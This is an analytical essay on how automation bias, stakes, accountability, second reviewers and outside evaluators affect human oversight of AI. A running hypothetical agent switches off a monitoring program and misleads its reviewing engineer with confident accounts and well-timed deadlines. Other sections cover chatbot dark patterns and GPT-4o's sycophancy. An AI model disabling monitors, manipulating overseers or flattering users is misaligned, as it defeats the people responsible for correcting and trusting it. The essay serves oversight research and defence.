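Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested for it in 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each radiologist sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists categorized correctly.

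| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. This is hard to square with the idea that specialists are nearly immune. It does support some discount for expertise, since the difference for the very experienced group is about 61% of the difference for the inexperienced one. In the invented trial, the agent's account raised engineers' confidence by 10 points, from 70%. If expertise reduced that effect in the same proportion, average confidence would be

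$$70 + 10 \times \frac{36.8}{59.9} \approx 76$$

which is still above the company's 75% requirement for release.

The proportion is only a rough guide. The study included only radiologists, so it compares junior specialists with senior ones and doesn't show how specialists compare with crowd workers. It is also unclear whether the engineer would count as junior or senior, because she could have 15 years' experience of testing software and less than one of testing agents.

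If the correct suggestions helped, the differences in the table also overstate how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly without any suggestions, and the very experienced ones 78%, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 45 and 33 percentage points. Measuring the effect would require a comparison group that read the same mammograms without suggestions.

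In a second mammography study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also fixed their eyes on the cancers less often and for less time, which may help explain why they missed more of them.

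If that is how advice misleads people, subject knowledge has an obvious weakness, because nobody can recognise a problem they haven't looked at. The chance that a reviewer catches a fault is the chance that she looks at the evidence multiplied by the chance that she recognises the fault once she sees it. Suppose an expert recognises 95% of the faults she looks at and a novice 40%, and that both open the logs in 60% of cases. A confident account from the agent then reduces this to 20% for both of them:

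$$\text{expert: } 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57 \;\to\; 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.19$$

$$\text{novice: } 0.6 \times 0.40 = 0.24 \;\to\; 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.08$$

The expert still catches more faults than the novice, but the account lowers her detection rate by 38 points and the novice's by 16, because hers started higher. On these assumptions, a laboratory study of novices would understate the harm to experts. Dratsch and colleagues instead found a larger effect among junior radiologists than senior ones, perhaps because the senior ones kept examining the image.

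Checking a model's work doesn't always protect overseers. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, computing students tested the model's programs themselves and still accepted more wrong ones after the model's training than before it.

### Professionals who ignore good advice

Professionals can also be harder to influence than they should be. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Half could use a language model alongside the usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Access to the model did not significantly change the quality of the physicians' reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, although the margin of error was wide (2 to 30 points).

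So the physicians got little out of a useful adviser. They may have distrusted its answers when these conflicted with their own, or they may have asked it poorer questions than the researchers did. Either way, a sceptic can fairly cite the trial as a case of trained people not uncritically following a fluent model. But the model's advice was often good, so resisting it probably moved the physicians further from their better-informed judgment. An engineer overseeing an agent can make the same mistake by dismissing its accurate report of a flaw in its own code. Her judgment then diverges from her better-informed judgment even though the agent didn't manipulate her.

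Scepticism is easy to mistake for discernment. Suppose one reviewer accepts 90% of an agent's accurate reports and 60% of its false ones, while another accepts 60% of the accurate reports and 30% of the false ones. The second is misled half as often, but both are 30 percentage points more likely to accept an accurate report than a false one, so by this measure they distinguish the two equally well. The second reviewer rejects more reports of both kinds, including 40% of the accurate ones. A study that counts only how often professionals follow bad advice would make her look like the better judge.

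Professionals' existing beliefs also affect which advice they accept. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that street-level officials, who apply rules to individual cases, trusted an AI's recommendations when these confirmed their own professional judgment. In experiments on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc similarly found that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm's predictions more than the expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias.

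This partly supports the sceptic, since it means that professional judgment acts as a check on advice that contradicts it. But the agent's account of the eight failures doesn't contradict the engineer's judgment, because after seven months of mostly good work she already expects the agent to be fine.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose she reviews 100 faulty versions of the agent over her career, and the agent describes every one as safe. Her first impression is that 60 look suspicious and 40 look fine. When she and the agent disagree, she opens the logs 90% of the time. When they agree, she opens them 10% of the time. If she always recognises the fault once she opens the logs, the number she misses is

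$$60 \times 0.1 + 40 \times 0.9 = 42$$

In 36 of the 42 cases, the agent only had to agree with her. A better engineer would have fewer wrong first impressions, so expertise does offer some protection. But it doesn't protect her when her first impression is still wrong, and an agent that had learned her habits could save its false explanations for those times.

### Telling professionals what is wrong with the system

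*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians trained in using AI could follow a language model's good advice and reject its bad advice. The 44 physicians were free to ignore the model's recommendations. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received some with deliberate errors. The second group's diagnoses were about 14 percentage points less accurate.

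Everyone in the trial had been trained, so the result doesn't show how much the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the result does show that the effect can be substantial even among people who have years of medical education, have received general instruction, and are free to say no. A sceptic would need to explain why engineers, who also learn about AI errors in general terms, should do much better.

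People don't learn from general training which fault a particular system has. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included a much more specific warning. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. To simulate work, the applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate repaying a loan, they received some money and decided how much of the proceeds to return.

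The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Finally, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. They were paid a few euros on average, depending on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

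The researchers told the professionals given the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. These professionals still followed it as often as their colleagues followed the fair model.

The participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. This finding fits the sceptical view much better than the radiology results do.

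The advice still affected the overall pattern of choices. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. So the AI's known bias affected the professionals' decisions as a group, even though they seemed to pay little attention to it in any one decision. The engineer's small daily choices about the agent are more like these hiring decisions than her one signature is.

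A more innocent explanation for why the warning made no difference is that the professionals were paid for picking applicants who performed well, and the generic models were more accurate, at about 91% to 92% compared with 85% for the fair ones. Some may have understood the warning and decided that the applicants' loss was not theirs. Interviews with 13 of the professionals support this explanation. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An engineer could similarly know that an agent has a fault and approve it because her employer wants the release. A company that mistook her approval for ignorance would respond with more training, which wouldn't fix the problem.

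The professionals also asked for better guidance on when to overrule an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, recommends giving decision-makers both. Feedback is easier to provide on loans than on decisions about releasing AI models, because a bank sees within a few years which borrowers repaid, while a company that holds a model back never learns what the model would have done if released.

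The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The Act relies partly on overseers' awareness, but the experiment with recruiters and bankers suggests that telling overseers about a system's fault may not be enough to keep it out of their decisions.

### Politicians, officials and the public

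Few executives and regulators could read the agent's logs, but they are used to weighing other people's advice. Political scientists have studied whether such experience changes how people respond to experiments, although their studies did not involve AI.

Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review collected experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, including current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. It covered 162 treatments, each a change to what some participants read or saw. After a correction for the large number of tests, the two groups responded significantly differently to only 19 treatments (12%). Taken at face value, this means that the public's response is a good first guess at how a regulator would respond, which would count against the sceptics.

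Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed Kertzer's finding but showed that it is weaker than it looks. They excluded 23 treatments that were placebos, were unrelated to politics or only checked whether participants had taken in the material. Only 28 of the remaining treatments significantly affected the public. The others may have failed to influence anybody, and an experiment that influences nobody will show no difference between elites and the public. The two groups differed significantly in 43% of those 28 treatments, and in 63% of the 30 treatments that significantly affected elites.

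Those higher percentages may be inflated, because counting only significant results tends to select overestimates that arose by chance, as it did in the published nudge trials. If chance exaggerated a message's effect on the public, a more typical result for the politicians would look like resistance. This could explain some of the 43%, and Guntermann and Lenz warn that the numbers are too small for strong conclusions.

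The comparison also measures only how far apart the two groups were, not which one moved more, so it can't show whether experience makes people harder or easier to persuade. In the earlier notation, it is a reason to assume a larger $M$ for officials and executives, but it doesn't indicate the sign of $\theta$.

Kertzer also looked at why elites and the public hold different political attitudes. According to the abstract, as quoted in part by Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), many of the differences come from the make-up of the two groups and not from the elites' expertise. On foreign policy, the correlation between elite and public attitudes ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across the surveys, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjustment for demographic characteristics.

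This is the best argument for reweighting the results from crowd workers. If officials differ from the public mainly in traits such as age and education, an adjusted sample of crowd workers could stand in for them reasonably well. But the evidence is about people's opinions before anyone tries to persuade them, and two groups that start with the same opinion of a model can respond very differently to an argument for releasing it.

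Expertise may matter least when a decision affects the decision-maker's own side. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, the political scientist Curtis Bram found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. An executive whose company needs a successful launch also has a stake in the outcome. The experiments don't show that an AI could exploit that interest, but they weaken the assumption that senior people set such interests aside.

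### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

The last kind of knowledge is the suspicion that the AI is trying to steer the person using it. Most experiments with professionals don't test this, because the AI's suggestions are simply wrong and there is no motive behind them to discover. The best recent evidence comes from crowd workers.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, recruited 150 Americans through Prolific to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained a dark pattern, a technique that steers users in ways that may go against their interests. There were five kinds:

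- flattering the user
- favouring one brand
- claiming human memories or feelings
- slipping in a topic that the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful

After each of these messages, participants either chose between two named options or decided whether to accept a suggestion. For example, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and gave one plain sentence to a nearby hotel that was cheaper and better rated. Participants could follow links to check both hotels, and could flag any message that seemed manipulative.

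The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group had no protection. Two read a briefing on the five techniques beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. In the last two, when a separate AI model detected a dark pattern during the conversation, an animated dog barked and asked the participant to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before going on.

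| Protection | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that could be dismissed | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged no manipulation in any of the ten messages, and no form of protection significantly increased flagging. But dismissible warnings significantly reduced how often participants followed the chatbot, by 18 percentage points. The share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. Participants who saw these warnings didn't report greater awareness of dark patterns afterwards, so they resisted the manipulation more without apparently noticing it more often.

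People can also recognize manipulation and still go along with it. Participants flagged claims of human feelings more often than any other technique, at 14%, yet they followed 73% of the recommendations that came with one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the product it promoted. In five studies with 7,286 people, teaching participants about emotional manipulation made them better at identifying it, but they got better at telling true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

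These results suggest that suspecting her agent may not protect an engineer from being manipulated by it. She might notice that its account is oddly flattering about her test design and still accept the explanation in the next paragraph. A sceptic could reply that planning an imaginary trip gives people no reason to act on a suspicion, and the researchers agree that the lack of real consequences may have made participants less careful. The engineer does have a reason, but she also needs a way to act on her suspicion within her hour, such as knowing which of the 420 tests to rerun.

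The experiment also had only 30 people in each group, so it could detect only fairly large effects. The briefings may have helped somewhat without producing a significant difference. The two kinds of warning did not differ significantly either, so it is too early to conclude that making people type a reply does harm. No group had a conversation without dark patterns for comparison. Some of the 71.7% must be suggestions that people would have accepted anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how well the manipulation worked.

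People may also follow fewer steered recommendations without having become more discerning. A barking dog might make them refuse more suggestions of every kind. The detector disagreed with the researchers' script on about a fifth of the messages, mostly by raising an alarm where the script had no dark pattern, so participants could have refused some good advice.

Noticing manipulation and resisting it are different things, which is another reason for trials with overseers to measure decisions rather than impressions. Even if many engineers said in a survey that they felt manipulated, that wouldn't show that the agent had changed what they approved.

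The engineer's company could try the approach that worked best with the crowd workers. A separate program could compare the agent's account with the logs and display a short warning beside any explanation the logs don't support. This would be easier for the engineer than constant suspicion, and it would direct her expertise to the evidence she was about to skip. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that such a monitor is a second layer of persuasion, and want independent auditors to check it. The monitor would also have to run where the agent couldn't reach it, since the agent had switched off a monitoring program in three of the eight failed tests.

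## Whether stakes, accountability and second reviewers protect overseers

Sceptics of the laboratory results have arguments besides overseers' professional knowledge. An engineer who signs off a release has more to lose than a crowd worker, has to answer for her decision, and works in a company where other people review it. Any of these differences could make her check an account she would otherwise have believed. Most of the research on these factors involves puzzles, flight simulators and older kinds of software, not an AI that is trying to mislead the person checking it.

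### A month's income for a right answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether large sums of money prevent well-known errors of reasoning. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for bonuses that were large by local standards. They randomly assigned whether each student could earn about $1.30 or about $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

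One question concerned breast cancer screening. In it, 1% of women have the disease, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078$$

People usually guess much higher, because they overlook how rare the disease is. The other tasks were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, a test of whether some cards obeyed a rule, and estimates that students made just after thinking about an irrelevant number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, calculated from the study's regressions, for every task except the estimates.

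| Task | Bonus of $1.30 | Bonus of $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Rare-event problems, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Rare-event problems, in whole numbers with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract version | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, everyday version | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. The irrelevant number influenced the estimates about as much as before. The students with more at stake tried harder and took about 40% longer, but an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results, who on average expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

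Enke and colleagues think that the students often lacked the right way of looking at a problem, which effort alone doesn't supply. If they are right, high stakes are less likely to make people reason well. But in every task except the estimates, the students had all the facts they needed on the screen, while the engineer can look up more. In the earlier example of an expert reviewer, the agent's account cut the share of faults she caught by two-thirds, because she opened the logs less often. High stakes would undo the whole loss if they made her open the logs as often as before, but they might achieve nothing if she spent the extra effort rereading the agent's account.

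She would also need enough time. Forty percent more time would extend her hour to 84 minutes, but the logs take a day to review. If her company gave her the day, her protection would come from the schedule rather than from her fear of making a mistake.

### Answering for the result or for the method

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their decisions to someone else. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves people's thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached the decision than about how it turned out. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards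 it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for reasons why they were right.

The difference between answering for a result and answering for a method is easy to see in the engineer's case. Suppose 5% of the releases that she would approve from the agent's account alone have a serious fault, and the company traces one in five of those faults back to her review. If she answers only for results, skipping the logs gets her into trouble 1% of the time:

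$$0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$$

If an engineer has to show a colleague which logs she opened before each sign-off, the colleague will notice every time she skips them. Holding her accountable for results also punishes bad luck, since even a careful engineer will occasionally approve a faulty release.

Holding the reviewer accountable for her method can reward the appearance of care. She could open all 420 test logs without reading any of them, or ask the agent to draft her explanation and then defend a review she never carried out.

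Most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, as Wilkins points out in a thesis. Work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues is an exception. Her NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching several gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced most events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

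The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed 3.9 of them on average. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried to restore that responsibility. People held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer such errors. Being accountable for some other part of the job didn't have the same benefit. By analogy, an engineer whose manager mainly asks whether the release is on schedule is accountable for timing but not for the accuracy of their decisions.

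Accountability did less for professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights, telling the pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by searching the data afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel responsible. Telling the pilots may have had no effect because professionals already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them. If engineers do too, reminding them that their name is on the form probably won't help much.

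### Two reviewers and one summary

Companies rarely let one person decide alone, and a second reviewer ought to catch much of what the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems and their errors are independent, they both miss the same problem only 1% of the time. But their errors may well be related. Write $p$ for each reviewer's miss rate and $\rho$ for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same problems. Then

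$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives

$$0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.055$$

So the two reviewers together miss 5.5% of problems, more than five times as many as they would if their errors were independent. The second reviewer catches less than half of the problems the first one misses, rather than the nine-tenths expected with independent errors. The correlation could be this high if both reviewers read the agent's two pages and neither opens the logs, because a false sentence that satisfies one engineer will probably satisfy another.

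A weaker second reviewer with separate evidence can help more than a stronger one who shares the first reviewer's evidence. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of problems, and the second is a newcomer who misses 30% but works only from the raw logs, so that her misses are independent of the first reviewer's. Together they miss 3%. In practice their misses wouldn't be fully independent, because some problems are hard for anyone to spot.

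In another flight experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew the aircraft, and the co-pilot watched the same screen while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than the students who worked alone. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a drop of that size, but it might not have detected a smaller one.

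Telling crews that they had to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that crews followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it didn't help them notice events that the aid had left out. An agent's failure to mention a disabled monitor is more like those omissions than like a wrong instruction.

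People may also make less effort when they know that someone else is checking. Skitka cites a study in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people did when working alone. Suppose each of the two engineers relies on the other and so misses 20% of problems, with the same correlation of 0.5:

$$0.2^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.12$$

The two reviewers now miss more than one careful engineer would alone. A company can avoid some of these misses by giving the reviewers different evidence and having each record a verdict before they talk.

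### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Before releasing such updates, the company ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it with a small share of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about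 sycophancy as such. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

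Two of the favourable signals had a common source, so the checks that failed were not all independent. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The trial then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model trained to please users was likely to do well in it. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

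Some invented numbers show how much each signal should have counted. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind. If users like 90% of sound updates and also 90% of sycophantic ones, a good trial result is no evidence at all, and the chance of a fault stays at 10%. Now suppose that testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault to

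$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

On these numbers, OpenAI should have given more weight to the testers than to the trial, even though about two-thirds of the updates that made testers uneasy would still have been sound. The real figures could be less favourable to the testers, because OpenAI's account doesn't include how often they had disliked an update that turned out fine. Their warning is also easier to appreciate now than it was before the release.

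OpenAI was misled by approval signals that it had designed itself. Nothing in its account suggests that GPT-4o was scheming to get itself released, and the model didn't argue for the update to anyone at the company. The case is still relevant to the engineer, because OpenAI had expert testers, several layers of review and an obvious interest in getting the decision right. It also supports the concern that training on approval can produce outputs that win approval without deserving it.

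OpenAI was able to reverse the decision within days because anyone who used ChatGPT could see the fault. Customers of the engineer's company wouldn't see that the agent had switched off a monitoring program, so a mistaken release could last much longer.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the metrics looked good. This makes testers' impressions a formal part of the decision. How much protection this offers will depend on how often OpenAI is willing to delay a popular update because of those impressions.

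### What a day's delay costs

High stakes are usually an argument for checking, but a company can also have a lot at stake in releasing quickly. In an earlier example, a day with the logs cost the engineer's company $1,000 and a bad release cost it $1 million, so the day was worth spending if it raised the chance of preventing a bad release by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose that each day's delay also costs $50,000 in sales. The day is now worth spending only if it raises that chance by more than 5.1 points:

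$$\frac{1{,}000 + 50{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.051$$

The company's losses may also be only a small part of the harm. If a bad release costs customers and others another $9 million, the total harm is $10 million. Counting everyone's losses, the day is then worth spending if it raises the chance by just over half a point. If the increase is between 0.5 and 5.1 points, a company that considers only its own money will tell the engineer to sign, because the day would cost it more than it can expect to save.

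Competition makes this worse, because a delay is more damaging when a rival is about to release something similar. It can also change the effect of accountability. Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to conform when they know their audience's views, so the engineer may do the same if she knows that her manager wants the release. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* lists users, technical design and organisations as three influences on automation bias, and this kind of pressure is one way an organisation could influence it.

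An agent could try to get her signature by mentioning the real deadline at the right moment, with no need to invent one. This wouldn't count as false urgency under any of the usual lists of manipulative tactics.

### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

Someone who earns nothing from a release doesn't face these pressures. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent in this sense, and says they should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. But evaluators with no financial stake can still depend on the company for information, and the correlated reviewers show why that dependence matters too.

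Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so if an AI system had misled the staff who wrote that report, the reviewers would probably have repeated the error. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

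A second reviewer who reads the same document can still find bad reasoning in it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument about the risk from models automating research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report as a result.

The arrangement that began in October gives METR much more to look at. Six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers then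 have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's, but other experts can't check whether METR missed something.

OpenAI's terms for its four assessors are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions Apollo Research accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

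Assessors' access to staff is limited too. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

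The GPT-4o update suggests why conversations with staff matter. The best warning was a few testers' unease, and an evaluator who saw only the test results would have found little wrong. One who heard about that unease in conversation could have asked more questions. Under Apollo's terms, though, the evaluator would have needed OpenAI's confirmation to publish what the testers said, because a feeling is hard to verify independently.

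Some of the new access should make the evaluators' errors less dependent on the company's. METR will be able to sample a model at different stages of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, read records of its behaviour and set its own priorities within that run. Evaluators can also now start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

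The timing of an evaluator's report affects who can act on the problems it finds. The principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less helpful for a misleading safety account, because the company could release the model before anyone outside learns that the evaluators had doubts.

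The stated aims of the four OpenAI assessments concern models, tests and monitoring systems. If the company's engineers stopped opening the logs, an evaluator could achieve all of these aims without finding out.

### Five thousand emails to a regulator

Regulators often depend on what other people send them, and correlated errors affect them as well. Suppose an agency proposes a safety rule for AI agents and receives 5,000 emails against it. If one campaign used the same AI tool to write many of them, the emails are not 5,000 separate judgments. With an average correlation of just 0.1 between them, they carry about as much information as ten independent ones:

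$$\frac{5{,}000}{1 + 4{,}999 \times 0.1} \approx 10$$

If the agency then drops the rule, the emails might not be the reason. Its members might have opposed the rule already, or ordinary lobbying might have persuaded them. To estimate the emails' effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as similar officials who voted on the same rule without receiving them. In such a campaign, people would also be using AI to influence a regulator, which is different from an AI system influencing decisions about itself.

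The agency can protect itself without settling any of that. It could phone a random sample of the people named on the emails and ask whether they wrote or approved them. It could also judge the arguments on their merits, counting each one once however many emails repeat it.

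## How repeated use changes trust and checking

After seven months with her agent, the engineer may check its work less and let a rare error through, because a good record makes checking look like a waste of time. But she has also had time to learn which jobs the agent does badly, so she may know better than a newcomer where to look.

### What a good record is worth

Suppose she knows nothing about the agent at first and considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, a starting point that statisticians call a uniform prior. After $n$ correct outputs and no errors, the error rate she should expect is

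$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

An overseer might put the chance that an agent's next output is wrong at 50% before she has seen any of its work, and at about 1% after 100 correct outputs. The 1% estimate is sound if the next task resembles the first 100. If those were small bug fixes and the next task is a report on the agent's own failed tests, the estimate could be far too low.

The formula also counts only the outputs she checked. If she checked 20 of the 100 and assumed the rest were fine, she should expect an error rate of 1/22, or about 4.5%. This may feel the same to her as having checked all 100, because either way she remembers 100 outputs and no problems.

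A good record can also end the checking that produced it. Say that a check takes five minutes and an undetected error takes two hours to repair. Checking saves time only while

$$\frac{120}{n+2} > 5$$

After 23 correct outputs, the expected loss from skipping a check is 4.8 minutes, so she stops checking. If the agent's true error rate is 6%, this is a mistake, because she loses an average of 7.2 minutes per unchecked output. But an agent with that error rate will get its first 23 outputs right about 24% of the time ($0.94^{23}$). So about a quarter of the engineers using it would stop checking too early without being careless, and would then be slow to discover their mistake. The calculation is invalid for an agent that behaves well only while someone is checking.

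Experience can also make a small amount of checking more effective. If the agent makes errors in 1% of ordinary tasks and 20% of database changes, then in 100 tasks, ten of them database changes, it will make 2.9 errors on average, two of them in the database changes. An engineer who has learned this and checks only those ten will catch 69% of the errors, while a newcomer who checks ten tasks at random will catch 10%. The advantage lasts until an update changes where the agent fails.

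### Permission requests in Claude Code

Some of the best evidence about repeated use at work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the acceptance rate at 97%.

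A high approval rate does not by itself show poor oversight, because most requests may be safe. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves 99%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97% but lets through nearly all the dangerous ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, a company needs to know what share of the dangerous requests each refused.

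Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of them probably just wanted the work done differently, but they must have paid some attention to the plan. The engineer's sign-off is more like approving a plan than approving one command among hundreds, so the 97% figure probably understates how careful she is.

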